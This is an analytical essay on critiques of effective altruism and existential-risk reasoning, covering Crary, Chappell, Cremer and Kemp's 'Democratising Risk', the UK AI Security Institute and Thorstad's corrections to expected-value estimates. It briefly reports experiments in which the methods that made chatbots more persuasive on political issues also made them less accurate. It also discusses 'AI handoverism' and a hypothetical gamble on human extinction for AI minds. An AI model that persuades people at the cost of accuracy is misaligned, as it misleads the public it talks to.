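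Crary objects to how MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord rank threats. They put rogue AI and engineered pathogens above climate change because they consider them likelier to cause extinction. Ord thinks environmental damage would mostly cause extinction indirectly, through political instability that makes other disasters likelier. Crary asks why an indirect threat should be less urgent, and suspects that rogue AI appeals to longtermists because it looks like a problem their existing tools can address.

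An expected-value reasoner should accept her question. If warming adds one percentage point to the chance of a war that ends civilisation, it adds as much risk as a machine with a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation directly. There may still be reasons to work on AI first, such as that other funders neglect it, but the distinction between direct and indirect causes isn't one of them. Her wider attack on longtermism weakens the case for AI safety less than she suggests. She rejects as empty the claim that adding happy people makes the world better, and so rejects calculations that count trillions of future lives. But a modest chance of catastrophe can justify precautions to protect people already alive, as the ultra-minimal argument showed.

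### Whether politics can go into the calculation

Richard Yetter-Chappell, who also made the ultra-minimal argument, gives the fullest reply to these critics. *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell 2023) defends what he calls "beneficentrism", the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among one's central projects in life. This view is much weaker than utilitarianism because it lets people keep other projects and refuse to harm some people in order to help others.

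Crary and two co-authors had written that injustices built up over generations are not something effective altruists can quantify. Chappell observes that they never say why. Any estimate of the harm done by racism would be rough, but so is any estimate of the value of humanity's whole future, and effective altruists make those anyway. He also does not think effective altruists must favour small, easily verified benefits over large, uncertain reforms. If that bias does harm, anyone trying to do the most good has a reason to correct for it. The evidence also need not come from randomised trials. Someone who believes that civil rights activism vastly improved society can take that history as a reason to expect a lot from similar activism now.

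He then puts a dilemma to anyone who says that effective altruism can't recognise the need for systemic change. If the total evidence suggests that working for such change is a better bet than the safer alternatives, effective altruist principles recommend the work. If it doesn't, the critics have no grounds for recommending it themselves.

This argument refutes the claim that politics cannot be estimated and answers most of Srinivasan's review, but it does not answer the objection that the company owes a debt to the village it defrauded. The second half of the dilemma assumes that the only reason to prefer an option is that it is expected to do more good, and someone who thinks the company should return the land has a different reason. Chappell discusses the similar case of Americans who feel bound to protect their compatriots from racism before they protect Nigerians from malaria. He suggests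 that people could meet such special obligations first, as long as the obligations are limited, and then do as much good as possible with what remains. This is a sensible compromise, but it concedes that some reasons are not part of the calculation and take priority over it.

The movement has also funded political work. Abi Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, says it was the first big funder of the American campaign to legalise more housing, and that it helped ban the pesticides that people in poor farming countries most often use to kill themselves. In Sri Lanka, such bans cut suicides by about 70 per cent. These are changes to laws with measurable results. Srinivasan could still say that they left finance, debt and ownership as they were.

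By 2025 MacAskill wanted the movement to take on more political questions about AI. His *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, based on a memo for a meeting called the Meta Coordination Forum, proposed expanding well beyond traditional AI safety to neglected problems such as AI persuasion and the concentration of power in human hands. This was closer to what Srinivasan had asked of him ten years earlier. But his stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the rise of AI safety as a movement in its own right, so her review fails the third check.

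Srinivasan returned to the subject in a 2023 foreword to a collection that Crary co-edited, writing that political critique should also ask what effects a movement has in the world, including whom it empowers and whom it silences. A true principle can still have bad effects if, for instance, rich people use it as moral cover. Chappell replies that denouncing effective altruism also gives moral cover to people who would rather not donate. By his figures, a good health charity saves a child's life for about $5,000, so if a critic talks one person out of donating $50,000 a year, about ten more children die each year. This is a strong defence of malaria charities, but it applies poorly to AI safety, where no one has a comparable figure, and Chappell acknowledges that the movement's other causes are more speculative.

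He also leaves the question of how effective altruists actually behave to sociologists. That is reasonable for a philosopher defending a principle. The omission matters more to anyone who wants to know whether a particular laboratory or government office overlooks things, because that depends on who works there and what they know.

### Whose safety, and who decides

In September 2023 the British government published the first progress report of its Frontier AI Taskforce, a new unit for studying the risks of the most advanced AI systems. The report called for "more technical experts" and promised to hire them at the speed of a start-up. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, responded in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. Their argument does not mention expected value at all:

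1. To make AI safe, somebody has to decide whose safety counts, which harms are significant, and how much justice or liberty to give up for protection.
2. Technical expertise doesn't settle these questions, and experts with narrow training tend to overlook people unlike themselves.
3. The Taskforce was looking for technical expertise.
4. So it was likely to repeat old mistakes, and to answer political questions without noticing that it had done so.

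Past mistakes are the most persuasive part of the humanist charge. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and the resulting cars killed women at much higher rates than men. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, often failed to detect dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the Covid pandemic.

The second example also shows what is right in Crary's argument. If an oximeter misses 2 per cent of dangerous readings in light-skinned patients and 12 per cent in dark-skinned ones, and nine in ten of the patients in a trial have light skin, the overall rate of missed readings is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 per cent. That might look acceptable, and a perfectly impartial evaluator could approve the device, because nobody will split the figures by skin colour until someone suspects that it matters. Once the figures are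 split, the disparity can be measured like any other problem. Chappell's reply applies after someone has thought to check, but it doesn't help anyone think of checking, and a team in which nobody has reason to ask may never do so.

Vallor and Luger do not separate the effects of narrow training from the question of who has the authority to decide what safety means. If narrow training causes oversights, the government can hire psychologists, lawyers and historians. But a historian has no more authority than a computer scientist to decide how much liberty other people should trade for safety. In a democracy, that decision belongs to elected politicians and the public. Hiring a more varied staff would improve the institute's measurements and might help it notice when a technical choice is really a political one, but it would not make the institute's decisions legitimate.

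### The British institute as a test

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Some of what it did next looks like what Vallor and Luger wanted. Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, became one of its research directors. In 2024 the institute announced £8.5 million in grants for research on "systemic" safety, which means protecting the society around an AI system as well as the system itself. Its researchers also worked on experiments, published in 2025, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to chatbots about political issues. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

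The hiring, the grants and the experiments came after the essay, so they pass the first check, but the interest in society behind them came before it. The progress report that Vallor and Luger criticised had announced that the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on new ways of governing technology, would join on secondment to develop "social evaluations" of AI models. The paper that set up the institute two months later listed societal impacts among the things it would evaluate, alongside dangerous capabilities, security and loss of control. Vallor and Luger were right about how narrow the Taskforce's language was, though its plans were a little broader.

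The essay's resemblance to the institute's later work is not enough to pass the second or third check, so this evidence doesn't justify crediting the essay with the institute's broader agenda. The resemblance has other good explanations. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots by 2024, so the chatbots' influence on opinion was an obvious thing to measure, and the many elections that year made measuring it urgent. Even if outside criticism helped, it came from many people besides Vallor and Luger. Before the government's AI summit in November 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter complaining that the summit had shut out the people most affected by AI.

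The institute's social research is also quantitative. An experiment with tens of thousands of participants addresses the worry that engineers will ignore psychology, but it has little to do with the judgement that humanists say calculation leaves out. Ministers, not researchers, decided which harms matter most. When they changed the institute's name, they said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on freedom of speech. Because elected politicians made that choice, it meets the objection about authority, though probably not in the way Vallor and Luger had hoped.

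### Doubt about the model

By the autumn of 2026 the argument had moved from book reviews to newspapers and government. The blogger Venkatesh Rao, who had been on friendly terms with the rationalist community for nearly 20 years, stayed closest to the original charge. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) is about the "EA formation", his name for the overlapping world of effective altruism, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. He thinks its members are good at expressing uncertainty within a model and bad at admitting uncertainty about the model itself. Someone may lower a forecast from 80 to 60 per cent and feel they have been humble enough, without asking what values the forecast assumes or who is entitled to set the priorities.

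Moral uncertainty is a good test of this, because effective altruists take pride in it. Suppose you are 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 40 per cent confident in a theory on which people have rights that nobody may trade away. To find the act with the highest expected moral value, you need an exchange rate between lives saved and rights violated. No such rate exists under the second theory, so by picking one you reject that theory while appearing to give it 40 per cent of the weight. Rao would say that his subjects should limit where they apply the method, but that they instead treat the failure as a problem for better analysis. Some scholars of existential risk have argued for a similar pluralism in their own field.

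Rao understates how much doubt there is in this community. Beckstead and Thomas, whose work grew out of it, showed that expected value theory has consequences almost nobody can accept, and even Crary grants that longtermists often insist on uncertainty between moral theories. Rao also relies on his long acquaintance with the movement, not on any count of what people in it do. Sociologists have since studied AI safety's epistemic culture directly. And a funder who rejects a common scale but has only one grant to give must still choose between a project that saves lives and one that protects rights. But she can decide by judgement, and say so, instead of presenting the result as the output of a formula.

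Olvera, a former diplomat, published her defence of effective altruism three weeks after Rao's essay. She describes the movement as a set of questions: how many people does this help, is anyone else working on it, would it happen anyway, and does it work when you test it? These are good questions, and they don't fit the caricature of effective altruism as a sect that worships calculation. But Rao's objection still applies. Anyone who asks "How many people does this help?" already assumes that the number helped is what matters, and the company that defrauded the village could answer all four questions without finding out what it owes.

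### Company ties and political attacks

Olvera was answering the Trump administration and the press, not Rao. Much of the criticism of effective altruism in late 2026 had little to do with quantitative reasoning.

Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead instead. This complaint is about conflicts of interest and would apply equally to people who had never estimated a probability. The remedies would be disclosure, independent funding or a ban on holding shares, rather than a better theory of value.

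His second objection is that effective altruists are too open to what he calls "AI handoverism", the belief that humanity should hand control of its future to an all-powerful AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in late November that he or his company supports this. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls the view mainstream among effective altruists and cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it. He adds that the general public strongly opposes it. The estimate does not show how those people reached their view, but the objection resembles Vallor and Luger's concern about authority, that a small group should not settle the future of the species on everyone else's behalf, however carefully it has reasoned.

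For some critics the two charges are connected. Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a company could replace the roughly 8 billion people alive with a trillion AI minds, each as happy as a person, and that the attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and otherwise leaves nobody alive. The expected number of happy minds is 100 billion, more than 12 times the present population, so anyone who maximises total happiness and ignores everything else should go ahead. That conclusion comes from two assumptions rather than from the multiplication itself: that all happiness counts alike, whoever has it, and that people get no say in whether someone gambles with their lives. Crary would recognise the first assumption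 as her "point of view of the universe".

Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) answers another accusation, that companies warn of extinction to advertise their products, distract people from present harms or win favourable regulation. He points out that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't answer Williams, because sincere people can still find it hard to restrain a company that employs their friends or funds their work.

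Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that administration officials blamed the movement for promoting AI "doom", and that critics called this a distraction from growing public concern about the technology. The administration thus sees effective altruists as alarmists who hold AI back. Williams makes the opposite criticism, that they are insiders who cannot bring themselves to stop it, but neither criticism depends on how well they calculate.

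Olvera replied that those who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 50 per cent are a loud minority. She suspects that many of them privately believe the risk is smaller and project certainty to make people act. If she is right, humanists and forecasters can both condemn this. She also says that AI safety is becoming a separate movement, that many newcomers join because they care about AI and not because of effective altruism, and that many people who do the work would rather not be labelled "AI safety".

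## The 2021 paper "Democratising Risk" and its reception

Unlike Srinivasan and Crary, who criticised effective altruism from outside, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were early-career researchers in the field they criticised. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they agreed that people should study how humanity might go extinct, but objected that the field had built one group's idea of a good future into its definition of existential risk. Its calculations could then look neutral because researchers had already made the most contentious choice when they defined the risk.

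Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in late December 2021. Her post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, was mostly about how some reviewers had treated the two of them, and commenters argued at length about both the paper and its reception.

### A vision of the future inside a definition

Cremer and Kemp called the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". They described it as a combination of three beliefs:

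- *Transhumanism*: there is value in exploring ways of living beyond present human biology, for example as enhanced people or digital minds.
- *Total utilitarianism*: the right thing to do is to maximise total wellbeing, so extra happy people make the world better, whoever they are and whenever they live.
- *Strong longtermism*: improving the long-run future is the overriding moral priority.

They meant this as an "ideal type", a simplified picture that individual authors match to different degrees. It fitted Bostrom best. He counted any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, and by maturity he meant roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. This definition covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years in which people live sustainably and as equals but invent little. Bostrom had made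 a similar point in 2002, when he wrote that without technology, given his definition of existential risk, "our chances of avoiding existential risk would therefore be nil".

The definition can reverse a recommendation even when people agree on every probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that developing some technology brings a 5 per cent chance of extinction and otherwise leads to technological maturity. Banning it cuts the chance of extinction to 1 per cent, but adds a 30 per cent chance that humanity survives without ever reaching maturity. Someone who wants to avoid extinction should support the ban. On Bostrom's definition, however, the existential risk is 5 per cent without the ban and 31 per cent with it, so under his maxipok rule the technology should go ahead.

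Later definitions leave out technological maturity. Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Cremer and Kemp thought this definition hid the value judgement instead of removing it. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe, and they saw no reason why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. This was a poor example, because nearly half of all children died in pre-industrial societies, as one commenter on the Forum pointed out, and most such societies were neither free nor equal, as another did.

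Cremer and Kemp have a better objection to the order of Ord's plan, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then holds a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Nobody can tell which events threaten that potential without some idea of what it is. They allowed that extinction is an exception, since almost everyone wants to avoid it, so their objection matters most for stagnation, collapse and dystopia, where people's values differ.

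"Democratising Risk" also argued that few people share the techno-utopian vision. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, 90 per cent of respondents were men. The paper acknowledged that neither survey asked the general public what it wants from the far future. It also granted that an unpopular view can be true, and argued only that relying on one such view is risky when nobody knows which view is right.

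### Numbers under deep uncertainty

Cremer and Kemp distrusted both inputs to an expected value calculation, the probability of each outcome and its value. They thought the method was hardest to use well when probabilities are low and very uncertain, as those of existential catastrophe generally are. Ord had put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, which the press often reported as the chance of extinction, although his category is wider. Cremer and Kemp could not see how anyone would check that figure, and thought that a number gives lay readers a false impression of scientific authority. Assigning a value to each outcome also requires choosing a theory of what is valuable, and readers who see only the final number may not notice that it contains a moral opinion.

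The paper also raised the problem of fanaticism and suggested ignoring risks below some threshold of plausibility. John Halstead, whose work on climate change the paper had criticised, replied in the Forum discussion that the criticism about fanaticism was unfair. He said that Bostrom and others like him had been the first to raise such problems in the academic literature, and that researchers close to effective altruism were doing much of the work on them. He added that the alternatives also have serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas's proof supports this last point, but it answers only the part of the objection about extreme cases. A better decision theory will not make the one-in-six estimate more reliable if nobody can check it.

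Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to learn from climate science and disaster research, where analysts study not only the hazard but also how exposed and vulnerable people are and how they respond. In one of their examples, governments spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and mask global warming. The spraying poses no obvious threat of global catastrophe, but if a nuclear war or a solar flare stops it for long enough, the masked warming arrives quickly, on top of the first disaster. Researchers who ask only whether each hazard could kill everyone on its own would miss this. Cremer and Kemp warned that a field looking for a single hazard that could do so "will end up writing science fiction". Ord ranked AI first in his estimates, although he called the case for AI risk the most speculative in his book.

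### Who should choose the risks

Cremer and Kemp proposed dividing the subject into four parts. The studies of global catastrophes and of human extinction would be largely scientific, while the studies of what is bad about extinction and of what kinds of society are worth having would be ethical. Researchers could then estimate the chance of extinction without first agreeing on how good the future might be. Cremer and Kemp also argued that researchers should state their moral and empirical assumptions openly, and that the field should recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs. They wanted policy recommendations to go through deliberative assemblies and wait for the approval of ordinary citizens, who would bear the risks.

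One of their reasons for this was that diverse groups make better decisions. They cited work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a more uniform group whose members are individually more accurate. But in Hong and Page's model, everybody scores the solutions in the same way. A varied group may therefore be better at working out how a pandemic would spread, but the result doesn't cover disputes about what future to aim for, which Cremer and Kemp cared about most.

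Another reason was that voters can block extreme measures. Governments have often taken new powers in emergencies and kept them, and the threat of extinction would give them a strong excuse to do so. The paper's main example was Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", according to which some future invention may make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states adopt intensive policing and surveillance. A Forum commenter objected that Bostrom had only asked what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and had discussed the danger of despotism at length. Cremer answered that Bostrom had published the argument in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and had promoted it to the public. The paper should have reported his caveats, but Cremer was right that they would not restrain a government that already wanted more surveillance.

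Some of the paper's historical evidence is weak. It states that democracy makes war less likely, but another commenter noted that the research it cites shows only that democracies seldom fight one another, and that scholars dispute whether they are more peaceful overall. The paper also credits a 1976 treaty with curtailing military research on weather modification, as proof that states can stop a dangerous technology. The same commenter found that the paper's own source describes serious technical obstacles to weather modification. States give up a weapon much more easily when it doesn't work, so the case is weak evidence about whether they would stop AI, which does work.

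### Three replies from the Forum

Someone who makes grant recommendations argued in the discussion that many worldviews lead to the same priorities as the techno-utopian one. For example, a person might want 8 billion ordinary humans to go on living on Earth for the next 100,000 years, and give future generations 1 per cent of the weight of the present one. If each life lasts a century, that is 8 × 10⁹ × 1,000 = 8 × 10¹² future lives. At 1 per cent, they count for as much as 80 billion present lives, ten times the number of people alive today. Even with no interest in digital minds or other galaxies, this person should care a great deal about preventing extinction.

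The reply works for whether to prevent extinction, but it does not settle how. This person would support the ban in the invented example because she does not need technological maturity, while someone following Bostrom's rule would oppose it. Cremer and Kemp made the same complaint when they observed that Ord considered AI the largest risk but recommended research on making it safe instead of a moratorium.

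Another commenter defended specialised communities, arguing that people who care most about the far future will naturally be over-represented in existential risk research, just as people with other values are over-represented elsewhere. On this view, each group gets more of what it wants by concentrating on what it cares about most. Someone objected that this fails when one group's policy, such as worldwide surveillance, would seriously harm everyone else. The commenter replied that democratic governments listen to many interests, so a small research field cannot dominate them.

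Specialisation is a good defence of a group's right to study what it likes, but a weaker one when the group advises governments. Cremer and Kemp had examples of such influence: a report by the UN Secretary-General had taken up the idea of existential risk, and Boris Johnson had cited Ord while prime minister. But the paper does not answer another of the commenter's points, that future people cannot sit in a citizens' assembly, so an assembly of the living also leaves out most of the people its decisions affect. Halstead added that majorities have often been badly wrong, for example about the treatment of women and of people of other races.

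The most pointed reply was that the paper did not argue against the approach it described. "Democratising Risk" says it is "unclear why" speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones would work better than outright bans, but it does not set out the case for that strategy. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to list open questions, much like a research agenda, and that covering the whole approach left room for only a short section on each. Her critic replied that pointing out unanswered questions is a way of arguing against something. The critic was right, because the introduction calls the approach too unrepresentative, too flawed and too risky to rely on, and a paper that makes this claim should present the other side's best arguments.

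### The warnings about funding

More than 20 people reviewed the paper before it came out, and Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of them as likely sceptics. According to Cremer's post, the two had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over whether to publish, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the people they criticised would be upset. Many reviewers argued with them respectfully and improved the paper. Others accused them of poor scholarship or bad intentions. Some, often senior scholars, told them privately that criticising the movement's central figures would cost them its funding, and tried to prevent publication.

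There is good evidence that people gave these warnings. One commenter doubted it at first, because he thought only a cartoon villain would say such a thing, but changed his mind after Cremer privately gave him details. Another had heard similar warnings several times from different people. Cremer's former adviser at the Future of Humanity Institute had no first-hand knowledge of the reviews, but was confident her concern was genuine.

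It is much less clear that the warnings were correct. Several funders wrote that such criticism would not count against an applicant, and one added that anyone who said otherwise did not speak for Open Philanthropy. Such promises are easy to make, and rejected applicants seldom learn the real reason. But Cremer wrote that her own experience with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite of what the scholars feared. A commenter pointed out that Kemp's centre did not appear in the funder's list of grants, so it seems to have had little to lose. Even a false warning can do damage, because a junior researcher who believes it may drop a paper that nobody else knew was planned.

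During the dispute, it emerged that Émile Torres, a fierce public critic of longtermism, had co-written an early draft, and some readers thought this might explain the hostile reviews. Cremer replied that the later paper was completely different and that the reviewers she had described knew nothing of Torres's involvement. If that is true, the early collaboration cannot explain their warnings. She acknowledged that the collaboration ended partly because of how people were likely to react to Torres's name.

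### Changes in how the movement receives criticism

The funders' assurances pass all four checks. The funders gave them after the paper came out, addressed its authors directly, cited the reported warnings as their reason, and had no other obvious reason to give them. MacAskill went further and offered to find money for "red team" work, deliberate attempts to find faults in the movement's ideas or in the practical conclusions drawn from them.

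In 2022, effective altruists held a contest with cash prizes for criticism of their movement. "Democratising Risk" may have helped create the demand for it. The timing fits, and the contest can be seen as MacAskill's offer on a larger scale. But the contest probably fails the second check, because its announcement is not among the later posts that the Forum automatically lists as linking to Cremer's. There is also no good evidence that the organisers gave her argument as their reason. The movement already had a habit of publishing its mistakes and had a lot of money to give away that year, so the demand could also have had other sources.

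The contest also favoured a different sort of criticism. Cremer and Kemp had asked who chose the values that go into quantitative models, whereas the top prizes went to close examinations of two such models, one that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses to compare charities and one that Open Philanthropy had used to forecast the arrival of advanced AI. This work is valuable and improves the calculations.

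Cremer's post had also demanded changes in how the movement governs itself, including protection for whistle-blowers, smaller and more varied funders, and more bottom-up control over how they spend their money. A commenter observed that only the large funders could break themselves up, and they had no reason to want to. After the collapse of FTX, MacAskill said publicly that he had been wrong to give such measures a low priority. Cremer, writing on the Forum as CarlaZoeC, replied that he was not solely to blame but could easily have made sure something was done, and that it was annoying that only a disaster had changed his priorities.

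She took the complaint to a wider public in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an article for Vox. She argued that effective altruists had become good at getting their ideas past the institutional barriers meant to restrain favouritism and bias. In her view, this works for a while but eventually damages intellectual rigour and fairness. She also recalled that she and Kemp had wanted their paper to create "breathing space" for other approaches to existential risk.

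### Changes in research

At least one person with some influence over funding changed his mind on points of substance because of "Democratising Risk". The grant recommender who argued that worldviews converge said he would put less weight on the idea that technological development is inevitable, and he now thought the division into direct and indirect risks was crude. He also saw a case for replacing "existential risk" with more precise terms such as "extinction risk", though he was unsure how much they would affect anyone's decisions. His response meets all four checks for a change of opinion.

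"Democratising Risk" had criticised the field for not considering stopping dangerous technologies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter stated that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is much like what Cremer and Kemp had argued. But it does not cite their paper, and OpenAI's release of GPT-4 a week earlier explains the timing much better. Some effective altruists had told Cremer in 2021 that they already heard proposals to stop or regulate AI development quite often.

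"Democratising Risk" received 4,402 downloads and about 18,000 abstract views on the repository where Cremer and Kemp first posted it. In 2024 it reappeared as a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by S. J. Beard and Tom Hobson. Both editors worked at Kemp's own centre, so their choice is weaker evidence of wider acceptance than a choice by unconnected editors would be. Still, the new version directs readers to two other chapters on democracy, which suggests that at least some researchers in the field had come to treat the subject as part of their work.

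The paper's main proposals have made less progress. The field's large funders still choose their own priorities, and researchers still advise governments without a citizens' assembly approving their advice. Cremer and Kemp (2024) begin the list of highlights they added to the republished chapter by stating that the techno-utopian approach currently dominates the study of existential risk.

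## Thorstad's objections to the calculated value of preventing extinction

Cremer and Kemp complained that the field's calculations contain a debatable idea of a good future. David Thorstad, a philosopher now at Vanderbilt University, accepts that idea for the sake of argument. He assumes that extra happy people make the world better, that future people count as much as present ones, and that one should maximise expected value. He argues that even under these assumptions, the calculated value of preventing extinction is far too high.

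Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, begins with Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives over the next billion years. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10⁸ lives. Thorstad objects that the calculation leaves out the other catastrophes that might end humanity later and the possibility that future people will have few children.

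### Three corrections

Bostrom's figure of 10⁻⁸ is a change in cumulative risk, the chance that humanity dies out during the billion years. Thorstad prefers to use period risk, the chance that it dies out in a given century. If that chance is always r, humanity survives N centuries with probability (1 − r)^N, and a billion years is ten million centuries. At 20 per cent per century, close to what several longtermists estimate for the present one, the probability of surviving that long is a decimal point followed by nearly a million zeros. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving requires a risk of about two in a million per century, which is 100,000 times lower. Bostrom's change in cumulative risk therefore assumes an enormous fall in period risk, mostly in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

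Toby Ord replied in the Forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that donors don't have to bring about this fall in risk themselves. If there is some chance that risk will fall anyway, whoever prevents extinction now also preserves the long future that might follow. As evidence that very low risks are possible, he mentioned the nautilus, whose family has survived for about 500 million years. Ord is right that donors need not cause the fall, but he suggests that a one in a million chance of it would be enough, and that is too small. On Bostrom's figures, it leaves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ expected future lives, so reducing extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 100 lives instead of 100 million. With a 10 per cent chance, it would be worth 10 million.

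The second correction is for background risk, meaning all the dangers that a project does not reduce. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its level. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which makes 10¹⁶ years of life. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 per century, which is within the range of one of their models, the spending saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10¹⁰ years of life, at $25 each.

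If the risk of extinction from all causes is 20 per cent per century, Thorstad's formula raises the cost to about $10,000 per year of life, because humanity, if saved from the pathogen, would probably soon die out from something else. If the money reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost is $50,000. By his reckoning, the best health charities save a year of life for about $100. At a total risk of 1 per cent per century, the two costs are $25 and $2,500, so in that case the increase comes entirely from assuming that the benefit lasts for one century.

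Thorstad adds in a footnote that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the size of the risk and the length of the future separately, although a riskier world has a shorter future. Ord said he would have liked to see more of this point, which can greatly change the result. For example, there might be two equally likely worlds, one with a 2 per cent chance of a biological catastrophe and only 10¹⁰ future people, and the other with no such risk and 10¹⁶ future people. Multiplying the average risk (1 per cent) by the average future (about 5 × 10¹⁵ people) gives 5 × 10¹³ lives. But the danger exists only in the world with the short future, so the correct figure is half of 2 per cent of 10¹⁰, which is 10⁸.

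Thorstad's third correction is to population estimates, which longtermists often base on how many people a planet could support. Demographers instead try to predict how many children people will have. Women worldwide had more than five children on average in 1965 and have about 2.3 now. According to projections that Thorstad cites, only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born if the average settles at 1.66, compared with MacAskill's figure of 5 × 10¹⁶.

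He also adjusts a model by Tarsney in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In Tarsney's version, preventing extinction is a better investment than global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would fill one planet before leaving for the next, so he allows them a thousand years for every five light-years. With this slower expansion, the risk must be below about 0.15 per cent per century.

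Ord thought the demographic scenarios were worth adding but would hardly change the expected value. A 90 per cent chance of 30 billion more births and a 10 per cent chance of 10¹⁶ still average about 10¹⁵ births. Falling fertility makes a huge population much less likely, but the average stays high unless such a population is extremely unlikely. Thorstad notes that digital minds could be programmed to value expansion, so anyone who wants a vast population may have reason to favour them over humans. Hendrycks fears something similar from utilitarians at AI companies.

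### Why constant risk limits the gain

Thorstad's best-known argument is in *High risk, low reward*, an article for the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. It uses a simple model, devised by Ord, in which every century that humanity survives has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it gets v, plus a (1 − r) chance of another v from the next century, and so on:

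v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v ÷ r

Someone who cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, raises the chance of survival by f × r. The gain is therefore

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

and the level of risk cancels out. At 20 per cent, surviving this century is worth 5v. Halving the risk raises the chance of survival from 80 to 90 per cent, a gain of 0.1 × 5v = 0.5v. At 2 per cent, surviving is worth 50v, but halving the risk adds only one percentage point, and 0.01 × 50v is again 0.5v. A more dangerous world offers more to prevent but less to save. Removing this century's risk completely gains v, the value of one century, however long the future could have been.

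In the model, the value of halving the risk is the same however high the risk is. This is awkward for longtermists who expect a high estimate of risk to strengthen their case. If a project instead lowers the risk by one percentage point, it is worth less when the risk is higher: 0.5v when the risk is 2 per cent, but 0.05v when it is 20 per cent.

The obvious objection is that later centuries may be much better than this one. Thorstad tried letting the value of each century grow with the square of the number of centuries elapsed. At a constant 20 per cent risk, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5v, and with the cube it is worth 60.5v. These values are still modest, but a sudden jump in the value of later centuries would make the cut worth far more. A commenter on Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the Forum version of the argument,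 thought that later centuries could be a billion times as valuable as this one, since humanity uses so little of the sun's energy. If that jump comes next century, the same cut is worth about 80 million v even though the risk never falls. Thorstad answered that an enormously valuable future matters less if we are unlikely to reach it. That is true, but the 80 million v already includes the effect of a 20 per cent risk in every century, so his case also depends on doubting that value will grow so fast.

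### If the danger passes

Pessimists about the present usually reply with the time of perils hypothesis, that risk will soon fall and stay low. Suppose it is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v + 999v = 1,000v, so cutting the risk by a fraction f gains

f × 0.2 × 1,000v = 200 × f × v

A 10 per cent cut in risk is now worth 20 centuries instead of a tenth of one. A high estimate of present risk again strengthens the longtermist's case, because there is more danger to remove and the future is still long.

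The result depends on how soon the danger passes. The table shows the value of a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, if risk stays at 20 per cent until the dangerous period ends. The first row follows from Thorstad's formula, and the others are his own results.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
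| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

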